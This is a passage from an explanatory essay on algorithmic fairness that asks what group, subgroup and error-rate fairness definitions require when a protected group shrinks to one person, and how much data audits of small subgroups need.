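# Individual fairness as the limit of subgroup fairness: what happens when the protected group is one person

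## What do group, subgroup and individual fairness promise?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or release on bail, treat people justly, and how to tell. Most of the field's tests are for group fairness, which compares averages between groups. For example, an auditor calculates the share of women and the share of men who get a loan, and passes the system if the two are about equal. Individual fairness sets conditions on how a system treats individual people, or pairs of people, without averaging over a population. Subgroup fairness lies between the two. It also compares averages, but across many narrow groups, such as single women over 60. As the groups get narrower, the promise seems to come closer to each person.

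### Three ways to compare groups

Most of the systems at issue are binary classifiers, rules that take a person's recorded features, such as income, age and past defaults, and return a yes or a no. Each person also has a true label, which for a loan is whether they would repay it. A yes for someone who would repay is a true positive, and a yes for someone who would default is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of people who get a yes among those who would default, and the true positive rate is the share who get a yes among those who would repay.

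Suppose a lender gives each of 200 applicants a score of 0.8 or 0.2, the estimated chance that the applicant will repay, and approves everyone with 0.8. The figures below are invented, and they include whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never learns.

| | 100 men | 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (score 0.8) | 50 | 20 |
| of whom would repay | 40 | 16 |
| of whom would default | 10 | 4 |
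| Rejected (score 0.2) | 50 | 80 |
| of whom would repay | 10 | 16 |
| of whom would default | 40 | 64 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 32 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 68 = 6% |

Statistical parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) writes this condition as P[D = 1 | A = 0] = P[D = 1 | A = 1], where D is the decision and A is the group. The lender fails it because it accepts 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

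A second family of definitions compares error rates across groups. Equalized odds, as *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) defines it, requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rate to match, though some authors use the name for equal false positive rates. The lender fails on both rates, because women who would repay are much less likely to get a loan than men who would repay, and women who would default are also less likely to get one than men who would default.

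Scores are calibrated if, among people with a score of s, a fraction s repay, or P[Y = 1 | S = s] = s. Group calibration requires this within each group. The lender's scores meet this requirement. Among people with a score of 0.8, 40 of 50 men and 16 of 20 women repay, which is 80% in both cases. Among those with a score of 0.2, 10 of 50 men and 16 of 80 women repay, which is 20% in both cases.

The lender is therefore fair by calibration but unfair by the other two standards, and fixing one fault can create another. The lender could reach statistical parity by approving 30 more women, chosen at random from the 80 it rejected. On average, 6 of them would repay and 24 would default. The acceptance rates would then match at 50%, but the women's false positive rate would rise to 28 in 68, or 41%, twice the men's. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* notes that,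 with so many definitions available, whoever designs the algorithm often makes the choice.

Which error matters most depends on how a positive decision affects people. In lending, it is usually welcome. In a system that recommends jail, a false positive means someone is locked up by mistake. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019) explain in *Average Individual Fairness* that equal false positive rates are appealing in this setting because they spread the harm of the system's errors proportionately over the groups. They add that this guarantee offers only limited assurance to any one person, because a rate is an average over other people.

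Statistical parity does not constrain which women get the lender's 30 extra loans. Suppose a manager hostile to women could guess who would default, and gave all 30 to women who would. Parity would still hold, but 34 of the 50 women with loans would default, against 10 of the 50 men, and the manager could cite those figures as a reason to stop lending to women. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy, one of their three examples of systems that satisfy statistical parity but are blatantly unfair from an individual's point of view. In another example, which requires no malice, the most talented people in one community go into engineering and those in another go into finance. An employer who recruits only from finance can then hire equal shares of both communities and still pass over the best candidates from the first.

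### Unfairness that separate checks miss

Parity for a group does not imply parity for the parts of that group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard illustration of why coarse groups are not enough. In its example, a population is split evenly by race, black and white, and by gender, with race and gender independent of each other. A classifier accepts every black man and every white woman, and nobody else.

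In a population with 100 people in each of the four combinations of race and gender, a classifier could accept all the black men and white women and reject everyone else. Men, women, black people and white people would each have an acceptance rate of 50%, because 100 of the 200 people in each group are accepted. An auditor who checked gender and then race would find perfect statistical parity both times. Yet the acceptance rate would be 100% for black men and white women and zero for black women and white men, which is the largest gap possible.

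Comparing error rates by race or gender alone also misses the disparity. If half the people in each combination of race and gender have a negative true label, the false positive rate is 50% for men, women, black people and white people, but either 100% or zero within each combination. The separate checks fail because neither race nor gender alone gives any information about the decision, although together they determine it. Kearns and colleagues named this effect fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party, and they stress that it can arise unintentionally.

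In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether it arises in practice in four datasets, which covered violent crime in American communities, bar exam results, students' grades and adults' incomes. They trained models to equalise false positive rates across groups defined by one protected attribute at a time, then searched for the subgroup with the worst violation. On three of the four datasets, these models were much less fair to subgroups than models trained with subgroups in mind. The exception was the bar exam data, where fairness on single attributes produced subgroup fairness almost automatically. The small number of protected attributes in that dataset (four) does not seem to explain this, because the income data had only three and showed a large gap.

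Reducing the violations made the model somewhat less accurate. On the crime data, the subgroup method cut the worst violation from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the model's error rose from 12% to 16%. The measure weights each gap by the size of the group, so for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population, this is equivalent to reducing a 26-point difference in false positive rates to under 5 points. The study measured these results on the same records it used for training. The violations it found are real for those records, but it may have missed larger ones because its search for the worst subgroup used a shortcut that can overlook them.

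Kearns and colleagues' remedy is to require equal rates across a very large collection of subgroups at once, such as every group defined by a combination of protected attributes. With d yes-or-no attributes there can be 2^d such groups, so ten attributes can give 1,024. Another team independently proposed the same step for calibration and called it multicalibration. Checks on single attributes are still useful. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) warns that when some subgroups have very few members, a system can treat most subgroups fairly and still fail on a single attribute, so its method monitors both levels.

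### Two older ideas of fairness to individuals

Dwork and colleagues had already proposed avoiding group averages by requiring that similar people be treated similarly. This requires a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, such as how close two loan applicants are in creditworthiness. The more similar two people are, the closer their chances of each outcome must be. The condition applies to chances because a hard cut-off always separates some pair who differ by almost nothing, whereas with a lottery the odds of a loan can rise gradually. Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. This approach, metric fairness, is what most authors mean by "individual fairness".

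*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) proposes a merit-based rule that a system must never favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one. A person's qualification is the expected payoff from choosing them, such as their chance of repaying a loan. The rule does not require equal acceptance rates, so a population that is less creditworthy on average may receive fewer loans. But if an applicant from that population is at least as creditworthy as an applicant from the other, the lender may not prefer the other applicant.

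A profit-seeking lender who knew everyone's true prospects would follow this rule anyway. But a lender has to learn those prospects by making loans, and until the evidence shows who is better qualified, the rule forbids favouring anyone, even as an experiment. Joseph and colleagues proved that this slows learning. In the simplest version of their problem, with k kinds of applicant, an ordinary learning algorithm starts to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k, while a fair one needs a number proportional to k cubed.

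The merit rule and metric fairness can disagree. If one applicant has a 71% chance of repaying and another has a 70% chance, the merit rule lets a lender who is sure of those figures give the first a loan every time and the second never. Metric fairness forbids this if the measure counts the two as nearly identical. If the chances are instead 90% and 20%, the merit rule forbids favouring the weaker applicant. Metric fairness allows it, perhaps for a product aimed at people with poor credit, because the two are so far apart that the condition barely limits how differently the lender can treat them.

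Both ideas can also conflict with group fairness, as the lender's repair showed. After the lottery, 30 women with a score of 0.2 have loans and 50 men with the same score have none. Any of those men can complain that a woman with the same score got a loan. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, opens with a similar complaint from a rejected job applicant and argues that the conflict comes from unstated assumptions about why the groups differ. If women face obstacles that lower their scores, then a woman and a man with equal scores are not alike in the relevant way, and a good measure of similarity would account for that.

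Neither idea requires the auditor to know anybody's race or gender once there is a measure of similarity or merit. This is a practical advantage where privacy law restricts the collection of such data or people decline to give it, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*. Both ideas still promise only comparative fairness. A lottery that ignored the applications would satisfy metric fairness, the merit rule and statistical parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes the complaint that a person is treated worse than others from the complaint that she is not treated as she should be. An applicant who loses the lottery despite an excellent record can make only the second complaint.

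### A person and a profile

Two 34-year-old women have the same salary and postcode, and each has missed one payment. One will repay her loan and the other will not. If the form records only their age, sex, salary, postcode and missed payments, no classifier can tell them apart. They have the same profile, meaning the same full combination of recorded features.

Binns takes this as a reason to doubt that individual fairness is really individual. Once designers have chosen the features and trained the model, everyone with the same features gets the same outcome, based on what earlier people with those features did. On this view, individual fairness still generalises about a group, which consists of everyone with the same features. To judge each case on its own, a decision-maker would have to look at facts that the designers had not included as features.

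As features are added, possible profiles also soon outnumber people. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 profiles, and in a large city each might fit many people. Thirty-three give about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive, so many profiles must fit no one. Dwork and colleagues briefly note that their theory covers the set of real individuals, which may be far smaller than the set of all possible encodings of individuals, and that a designer who sees only a sample of those individuals has to extend the rule to the rest.

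The subgroups of Kearns and colleagues are also sets of profiles. Membership depends only on a person's protected attributes, so two people who match on those attributes belong to the same subgroups. With race and gender alone, the smallest group in the example still has 100 members. Adding enough attributes shrinks some groups to one person. Such a group has one member only because nobody else in the data has the same attributes, and a new applicant who shared them would also belong to it.

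Kearns and colleagues offer subgroup fairness as a middle ground between coarse groups and individuals, but their example can be extended indefinitely. Suppose a third attribute is added, whether a person is over 40, and a classifier accepts anyone to whom an odd number of the words "black", "male" and "over 40" apply. If all eight combinations of attributes are equally common, men, black people and the over-40s each have an acceptance rate of 50%, and so does every pairing, such as black men or women under 40. Only an auditor who combines all three attributes will find that some groups are always accepted and the others never are. Adding a fourth attribute to the rule would hide the unfairness from that auditor too. If each finer division can expose unfairness that a coarser one conceals, one could go all the way and treat every person as a group of one.

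## What does a group definition demand when the group is one person?

A singleton guarantee applies a group definition to every one-person group at once. The acceptance rate for a group of 100 women is an average over all of them, but for a group of one woman it depends on her alone. If the classifier is deterministic, always giving the same answer for the same features, her rate is either 0% or 100%. If it is randomized, her rate is her probability of being accepted.

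The guarantee requires different things depending on the definition and on whether any profile is mixed, meaning that it fits both someone with a positive label and someone with a negative one. The two 34-year-old women with identical forms share a mixed profile because only one of them will repay.

| Definition | Requirement for each person | If no profile is mixed | If even one profile is mixed |
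|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | The same chance of a correct decision as everyone else | A perfect classifier passes | Only a fair coin toss for everyone passes |
| Statistical parity | The same chance of a yes as everyone else | Only a lottery with equal odds passes | Only a lottery with equal odds passes |
| Equalized odds | The same chance of a yes as everyone with the same label | A perfect classifier passes | Only a lottery with equal odds passes |
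| Calibration to outcomes | A score equal to the person's outcome, 0 or 1 | A perfect score passes | Nothing passes |
| Calibration to probabilities | A score equal to the chance of a positive outcome for the person's profile | A perfect score passes | A score that is correct for every profile passes |

A lottery with equal odds includes the extreme cases of approving everyone and approving no one.

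### Equal accuracy and equal acceptance

A deterministic classifier is either right or wrong about each person, so its accuracy on a group of one is 1 or 0. For accuracy to be equal across these groups, the classifier must be right about everyone or wrong about everyone. Being wrong about everyone takes just as much knowledge, because reversing every answer would give a perfect classifier. The lender with 200 applicants doesn't meet this requirement, because it is wrong about 40 of them (14 who get loans and would default, and 26 who would repay but are denied loans) and right about the rest.

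A lottery does not help much. Suppose the two women with identical forms each have a chance p of getting a loan. The decision is correct with probability p for the woman who would repay and 1 − p for the woman who would default, so their accuracies are equal only if p is one half. Everyone else's accuracy must then be one half as well. A person's accuracy is either their chance of getting a loan or their chance of being refused, so one such pair forces the lender to give every applicant a 50% chance of a loan.

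Balashankar and Lees (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*. As the number of sensitive attributes grows, some subgroups shrink to one person or none, and they consider it evident that no classifier with non-trivial accuracy can then be fair. If fairness means equal accuracy, this is slightly too strong, since a perfect classifier would pass, but it holds for any deterministic classifier that is right about some people and wrong about others.

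Statistical parity ignores labels, so its limit only requires that everyone have the same chance of a yes. If the lender still wants to make 70 loans, it has to draw 70 of the 200 applicants at random. Only 82 of the applicants would repay, so on average about 29 of the 70 borrowers would repay, compared with 56 when the lender used its scores. Even a lender that knew exactly who would repay could not use that knowledge to choose borrowers.

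### Equal error rates

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines equalized odds for a protected attribute with values of any kind, so the attribute could even be a person's identity. The decision may then depend on the label but not on who the person is.

Let p(i) be person i's chance of a yes. If person i has a negative label, p(i) is their false positive rate, and they have no true positive rate. If the label is positive, p(i) is their true positive rate, and they have no false positive rate. Equal rates across all singletons therefore leave only two numbers:

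- p(i) = f for everyone with a negative label
- p(i) = t for everyone with a positive label

The classifier uses only profiles, not labels, so two people with the same profile have the same chance of a yes. In a mixed profile, one person's chance is f and the other's is t, so f = t. Everyone in the population then has the same chance of a yes, including people whose profiles are not mixed.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) plots classifiers on a graph with the false positive rate on one axis and the false negative rate (the share of people with positive labels who get a no) on the other. A lottery that says yes with probability f has a false positive rate of f and a false negative rate of 1 − f, so it lies on the diagonal where the two rates sum to 1. Every classifier that does better than chance lies below that diagonal. With a mixed profile, the singleton version of equalized odds rules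 out all of those better classifiers.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, uses a weather example to show why this is too much to ask. A year ahead, a forecaster predicts the weather for ten winter days, giving city A an 80% chance of rain each day and city B 20%. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecast could hardly have been better, but the mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days were just as sunny as B's and were given a much higher chance of rain. The only way to satisfy her is to give both cities the same forecast, because the forecaster could not tell A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance.

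If no profile is mixed, f and t can differ, but even a tiny difference requires knowing exactly who will repay. Suppose a lender gives everyone who would default a 50% chance of a loan and everyone who would repay a 51% chance. This is barely more useful than a lottery, yet anyone who saw the odds could work out every applicant's label. A lender whose predictions are good but imperfect can satisfy the guarantee only by ignoring them.

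A dataset can make the guarantee look easier to meet than it is. If the records are so detailed that no two people in the data share a profile, then no profile has both labels, and a table that stores each person's label meets the guarantee on that data. The guarantee would fail if a new applicant had a stored profile but the opposite label.

### The merit rule as a singleton guarantee

Kearns and colleagues observe that, in binary classification, the merit rule of Joseph and colleagues can be viewed as requiring equal false positive rates across singletons. Each rate is an average over the classifier's own randomness, not over people. Suppose a person's qualification is their label, which is whether they would repay a loan or default. The rule requires equally qualified people to have the same chance of getting a loan, so everyone who would default has the same chance f, and everyone who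 would repay has the same chance t. The rule also forbids favouring the less qualified, so f cannot be greater than t.

In *Average Individual Fairness*, Kearns and colleagues say this promise is appealing because nobody runs a higher risk of harm from the classifier's errors than anyone else. They add that satisfying it non-trivially requires strong realizability assumptions, namely that the true labels follow from the features by a rule of some known type. If the features determine every label, no profile is mixed, and f and t can differ.

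The type of rule also affects how long a fair algorithm takes to learn it. Joseph and colleagues showed that if expected payoffs are a linear function of the features, it can learn in a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the number of features. If instead people repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past defaults, the number of rounds grows exponentially.

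The merit rule in its original form avoids the collapse into a lottery because it compares expected payoffs rather than labels. Two women with identical application forms are equally qualified under this rule even if one will default. A lender may favour applicants whose profile gives them an 80% chance of repaying over those with a 20% chance. A future defaulter with the first profile is then more likely to get a loan than one with the second, so false positive rates differ between singletons. The two requirements match only if every expected payoff is 0 or 1.

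### Calibration

The usual version of calibration compares scores with outcomes. In a group of one, the share who repay is either 100% or 0%, so the score must be 1 for a person who will repay and 0 for a person who will not. This is impossible with a mixed profile, because the two women need different scores and the lender can only give them the same one.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues compare scores with probabilities instead. They write p* for a person's probability of a positive outcome given all the information available to the algorithm. Among the members of a group with a score of v, the average p* must be within a small tolerance of v. For a singleton, the score must match the person's own p*. If the profile x is all that the algorithm has to go on, this is P[Y = 1 | X = x], which is the same for everyone with that profile. (Philosophers and statisticians dispute whether one particular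 person has a true probability at all.)

The two versions agree closely when many people have the same score and their outcomes are independent enough. Among 10,000 people who each have an 80% chance of repaying, the share who repay will usually be within one percentage point of 80%. For one such person, the share will be either 0% or 100%, so even a correct score of 80% will differ from the outcome by 20 or 80 points.

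Unlike the other definitions, calibration requires accuracy in the limit, not equal treatment. With coarse groups, a lender can be calibrated simply by giving every man a score of 0.5 and every woman 0.32, since 50 of the 100 men and 32 of the 100 women would repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that such averaging hurts the qualified members of a group. Finer groups allow less averaging, and at the finest level every profile needs its own correct score. The researchers conclude that protecting every subpopulation this way would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample cannot provide.

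This limit conflicts with the one for error rates. Suppose a lender uses each applicant's score as their chance of getting a loan. Calibration to probabilities then gives people with an 80% profile an 80% chance and people with a 20% profile a 20% chance. Both profiles are mixed, so equalized odds for singletons would require their chances to be equal. *On Fairness and Calibration* describes the same conflict between larger groups with different base rates (shares of people with positive labels). Unless predictions are perfect, keeping calibration means relaxing equalized odds. Singletons are the most extreme case, because the base rate in a group of one is either 0% or 100%.

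### Weighting groups by size

So far, a gap has counted in full however small the group. Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by the size of the group, which leads to a very different limit. For statistical parity, they define two quantities for each group g:

- α(g) is the group share, the fraction of the population that belongs to g
- β(g) is the disparity, the absolute difference between the acceptance rate in g and the overall acceptance rate

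A classifier is fair if α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ for every group g in a chosen collection, where γ is a tolerance set in advance. For false positives, α(g) is the fraction of the population that belongs to g and has a negative label, and β(g) is the absolute difference between the false positive rate in g and the rate in the whole population.

In a population of N people, a singleton's share is 1/N. The disparity cannot exceed 1, so the product of share and disparity cannot exceed 1/N. Once 1/N is at most γ, every singleton passes no matter how the classifier treats that person. With a tolerance of 0.005, roughly the level that the subgroup method reached on the crime data, this happens once the population reaches 200. The lender could arbitrarily reject any one of its 200 applicants without violating the constraint. In a population of a million, it could do the same to any group of up to 5,000. Kearns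 and colleagues say that they need the weight for statistical estimation, but that does not settle whether discounting harm to small groups is morally acceptable.

Shrinking the groups to one person can therefore have two opposite results. If γ stays fixed while the population grows, the guarantee to each person eventually requires nothing. If γ is zero, everyone must have exactly the same chance of a yes, whatever the weights, because the product of weight and disparity is zero only when the disparity is zero. Between these extremes, a person's chance may differ from the overall acceptance rate by up to γ × N. With 200 applicants, a tolerance of 0.001 and an acceptance rate of 35%, everyone's chance must be between 15% and 55%. To give the same protection in a population ten times larger, the auditor must make γ ten times smaller.

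### The people a classifier gets wrong

Larger groups can also cause trouble. Kearns and colleagues point out that nobody can insist on statistical fairness for every possible subgroup, because any imperfect classifier would be unfair to the group of people it misclassified, on whom its accuracy is zero by definition.

Weighting by size does not solve this problem, because the misclassified group can be large. The lender gave loans to 14 people who would default. As a group, they have a false positive rate of 100%, while the overall rate is 14 in 118, or 12%. They make up 7% of applicants, so the weighted disparity is 0.07 × 0.88, or about 0.06, which is twelve times a tolerance of 0.005. If we apply the same measure to accuracy, a classifier with error rate e has a weighted disparity of e × (1 − e) for the people it got wrong, which is 0.16 for this lender.

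Kearns and colleagues therefore also count only groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes. Technically, the collection of groups must have bounded VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of rules can fit. They regard demanding fairness for the misclassified group as a form of overfitting, in which a requirement follows the accidents of one dataset. If two women with identical forms both get loans and only one later defaults, she belongs to the misclassified group and the other does not, but no rule based on their forms could separate them.

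Some groups that an auditor discovers afterwards do deserve attention. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked their potential, or they may just have been lucky. To tell the difference, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask whether someone could have identified the set efficiently from the data available at the time. People wrongly refused loans would have a good complaint if most of them were single women over 60, but not if all they had in common was that they would have repaid.

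*Fair for All* (2020) instead keeps every group and accepts a weaker guarantee. It uses randomized classifiers, because a deterministic one that makes mistakes always has zero accuracy on some group. Suppose 100 applicants share a profile, and 80 of them would repay. Approving them all gives an accuracy of 100% for those who would repay and zero for those who would default. Giving each applicant an 80% chance of a loan changes these figures to 80% and 20%, so each group's accuracy equals its share of the 100. The paper concludes that a guarantee covering all groups at once has to be proportionally weaker for smaller groups. For one person in a large population, the guarantee is almost nothing, as it is with the weighted constraint.

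### Measuring the total inequality

Another approach is to measure how much unfairness there is in total and see how much of it lies between groups. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, do this with generalized entropy, a family of indices that economists use to measure income inequality. In place of income, they use the benefit b that each person gets from the classifier. A correct decision counts as 1, an undeserved yes as 2 and an undeserved no as 0. For n people with an average benefit of μ, the index in their experiments is:

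E = (1 / 2n) × the sum over all people of [(b / μ)² − 1]

The index is zero when everyone has the same benefit. For any division of the population into separate groups, the index is exactly the sum of two parts. The between-group part is what the index would be if everyone received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

The paper illustrates this with ten people in groups of two, four and four. One of its classifiers wrongly accepts two people and wrongly rejects two others, which gives a total index of 0.2. The table shows how this total splits for the three original groups, for five pairs made by halving the two larger groups, and for ten groups of one.

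| Division of the ten people | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| Five pairs | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Ten singletons | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Speicher and colleagues proved that dividing groups further never reduces the between-group part of inequality. Once each group has one member, no inequality remains within groups, so the between-group part equals the total. In *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) therefore describe the index for individuals as an extreme case of group fairness.

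Each singleton has a weight of only 1/n here too, but the index remains meaningful because it adds up everyone's contributions, whereas the weighted constraint of Kearns and colleagues checks each group separately. However, a low total guarantees little to any one person. If a classifier is right about 199 people and wrongly rejects the 200th, the index is only 0.0025.

The index also shows that removing unfairness between groups can leave the total unfairness across individuals unchanged. In the example with ten people, the classifier could correct one undeserved yes in the second group and make a new one in the third. All three groups would then have an average benefit of 1, so the between-group part would fall from 0.025 to zero, but the total would still be 0.2. In experiments on income and criminal justice data, Speicher and colleagues found that existing methods for removing unfairness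 between groups could increase the total.

But a lower index does not always mean a better classifier. Suppose 100 applicants share a profile and 40 of them would repay. Rejecting them all is wrong for 40 people and gives an index of 0.33. Approving them all is wrong for 60 people but gives an index of only 0.05, because the benefits are then 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, so they differ less relative to their average. Speicher and colleagues proved that accuracy and the index can conflict in this way whenever some profile has a chance of a positive label above zero and below one half. The result also depends on how the benefit is defined. If every yes counts as 1 and every no as 0, whether deserved or not, the index for singletons is zero only when everyone gets a yes or, in a lottery where the benefit is each person's chance of a yes, when all the chances are equal. Statistical parity requires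 the same thing when each group is one person.

### Why metric fairness is not this limit

Metric fairness, usually called individual fairness, requires that the difference between two people's chances of a yes be no greater than the distance between them. Despite its usual name, it is not the limit of equalising rates over smaller and smaller groups. A singleton guarantee instead equalises a rate across everyone, or everyone with the same label, however different they are.

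Metric fairness and a group definition applied to single people can each hold without the other. Metric fairness lets a lender treat applicants with excellent and terrible credit very differently, but statistical parity for singletons does not. Suppose two applicants differ only by a few dollars of income, and one will repay while the other will not. A perfect classifier approves the first and rejects the second. It satisfies equal accuracy and equalized odds for singletons but violates metric fairness if the similarity measure counts the two applicants as nearly identical.

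Metric fairness and group definitions applied to singletons coincide only for special measures of distance. If the distance between any two people is zero, metric fairness requires a lottery with equal odds, as statistical parity does for singletons. If the distance is zero between people with the same label and 1 between people with different labels, metric fairness requires the same chance for everyone with the same label, which gives the two chances f and t of equalized odds. Similarly, Joseph and colleagues note that a weaker version of their own rule, which requires equal chances only for people with equal expected payoffs, is a special case of Dwork and colleagues' definition.

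In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) define a coarser version of metric fairness that averages over pairs of people. They take a collection of sets of pairs and require that, within each set, the average difference between the two people's predictions exceed the average distance between them by no more than a small tolerance. If every pair has a set to itself, this becomes metric fairness with the same tolerance. Kim and colleagues require each set to contain a minimum share of the pairs, because a small sample of distances cannot guarantee fairness for every pair.

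## How much data does a fairness check need as the group shrinks?

The definitions so far assume someone knows every rate exactly. An auditor normally has only a sample, such as a few thousand past decisions, and wants to know how the system treats everyone, including people who have not applied yet. A smaller group has fewer members in the sample, so the auditor can learn less about it.

### Sampling error

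Suppose a classifier is right about 85% of single women over 60. A sample of 100 such women might contain 80 correct decisions or 90, purely by luck. The difference between the rate in the sample and the true rate is the sampling error. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure its typical size with a textbook formula:

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) / n)

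Here a is the accuracy and n is the number of group members in the sample. About 90% of the time, the sample's accuracy falls within 1.64 standard errors of the true one. For a true accuracy of 0.85, this gives:

| Group members in the sample | Margin (1.64 standard errors) | Likely accuracy in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 83% to 87% |
| 100 | 0.059 | 79% to 91% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 66% to 100% |

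An auditor does not know the true accuracy, so they have to use the sample's accuracy in the formula instead. In a sample of one person, that accuracy is 0 or 1, so a × (1 − a) is zero and so is the margin. A margin of zero would mean that one correct decision about a woman proves the classifier is never wrong about women like her, but a classifier that is right only 10% of the time would still be right about a single woman one time in ten. The formula can fail for ten people too. If the true accuracy is 85%, about one in five samples of ten people will contain no mistakes, and the auditor would again calculate a margin of zero.

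To estimate the accuracy to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the auditor needs 1.96 standard errors to equal 0.05. That requires 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 196 members. Halving the margin requires four times as many members, because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n.

If the group is one person in 1,000, a random sample must include about 196,000 people to contain 196 members on average, and about 220,000 to be fairly sure of containing that many. Estimating a false positive rate takes even more data, because only members with a negative label count, such as those who would default on a loan. If 15% of these future defaulters would get a loan, the auditor needs 196 of them. If they make up a fifth of the group, the auditor needs 980 group members, which takes a sample of about 980,000 people.

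These figures are for measuring a rate. Detecting a large gap takes fewer people, but a small group may still have too few. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 0.15 in subgroups of different sizes and counted how often a statistical test confirmed it. The test confirmed the gap in about 95% of runs when the subgroup had 120 members and about 9% when it had five.

With very few members, even the largest possible gap may prove nothing, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out. Suppose a lender rejects half of all applicants, and an auditor finds that it rejected all four members of some group. A lender that ignored group membership would do this by chance one time in 16, or about 6%, which is more than the 5% that statisticians conventionally allow. (Some tests are designed for small groups, but they cannot create evidence that the sample lacks.)

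### How quickly groups multiply

In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued over a seniority system that disadvantaged Black women. The court would not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, rather than Black people or women in general. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) reports that the judge was worried about the proliferation of protected classes. The example of the Black men and white women in the first section shows what such a ruling can miss, but the judge was right that the number of classes multiplies when attributes are combined.

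Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, to 2^n for n attributes, and halves their average size. Attributes with more than two values multiply the groups faster. Himmelreich and colleagues count the groups for a modest European list:

- three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a person is non-white
- gender, with three values
- nine ethnic backgrounds
- twelve nationalities or localities

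This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups. An audit of 10,000 people would average fewer than four people per group. Adding age, another protected attribute, in five bands would raise the count to 12,960 groups, more than the number of people in the audit.

The European list is not unusually long. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes a typical social survey with six options for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for sexual orientation, which makes 2,520 combinations. It also points out that there is no clear rule for when to stop adding intersections.

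If the 2,592 groups were all the same size, an auditor would need about 508,000 people to get 196 in each. Real groups differ greatly in size, and the smallest determine how large the sample must be. Himmelreich and colleagues give the example of Hungarian Roma, a minority within a nationality that is itself a small part of Europe's population. The data are also expensive, because someone has to establish what the right decision would have been in each case.

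Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a classifier is exactly 85% accurate in all 2,592 groups and the auditor tests 100 people from each. About one group in 20, or 130 groups, will fall outside its 95% margin by chance, and in several the measured accuracy will be off by more than ten points. To be 95% confident that every margin holds at once, the auditor must use a cut-off of about 4.3 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. For a margin of five points, each group then needs about 930 members instead of 196.

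However, that requirement grows slowly. For a million groups, the cut-off is about 5.5 standard errors and each group needs about 1,500 members. The chance of a badly wrong estimate falls so fast with more data that a few more people per group can offset a huge increase in the number of groups. Small group size is therefore a much bigger statistical obstacle than the number of groups.

### Why theorems still promise success

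Kearns and colleagues proved that one sample can be enough to check a huge or even infinite collection of subgroups. They note that with d protected attributes, an auditor can estimate 2^d averages to within ε using a number of people proportional to d/ε². Ignoring constants, 200,000 people would be enough for 20 attributes, which give about a million groups, with an error of 0.01.

This is possible because the theorem limits the error in the disparity multiplied by the group's share of the population, and not the error in the disparity itself. For statistical parity, this product can be written as the difference between two quantities:

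- the fraction of all people who are in the group and accepted
- the group's share multiplied by the overall acceptance rate

In the lender's data, 20 of the 200 applicants are women who got loans, which is 10%. Women are half of the applicants and the overall acceptance rate is 35%, so the second quantity is 17.5%. The weighted disparity is the difference, 7.5 percentage points. The auditor always divides by the size of the whole sample, never by the number of women, so the calculation remains stable even when a group has almost no members.

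To recover the disparity inside the group, the auditor has to divide the weighted disparity by the group's share of the population, which also magnifies the error. Suppose the weighted disparity is accurate to within 0.01. The disparity inside the group is then accurate to within 0.02 if the group is half the population, 0.1 if it is a tenth, and 10 if it is one person in 1,000. An error margin of 10 is useless, because a disparity between two rates can never exceed 1.

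The theorem also requires the collection of groups to have a limited VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of people that the collection can separate in every possible way. The collection can do this if, for every subset of those people, including none and all of them, it has a group that contains everyone in the subset and nobody else from the set.

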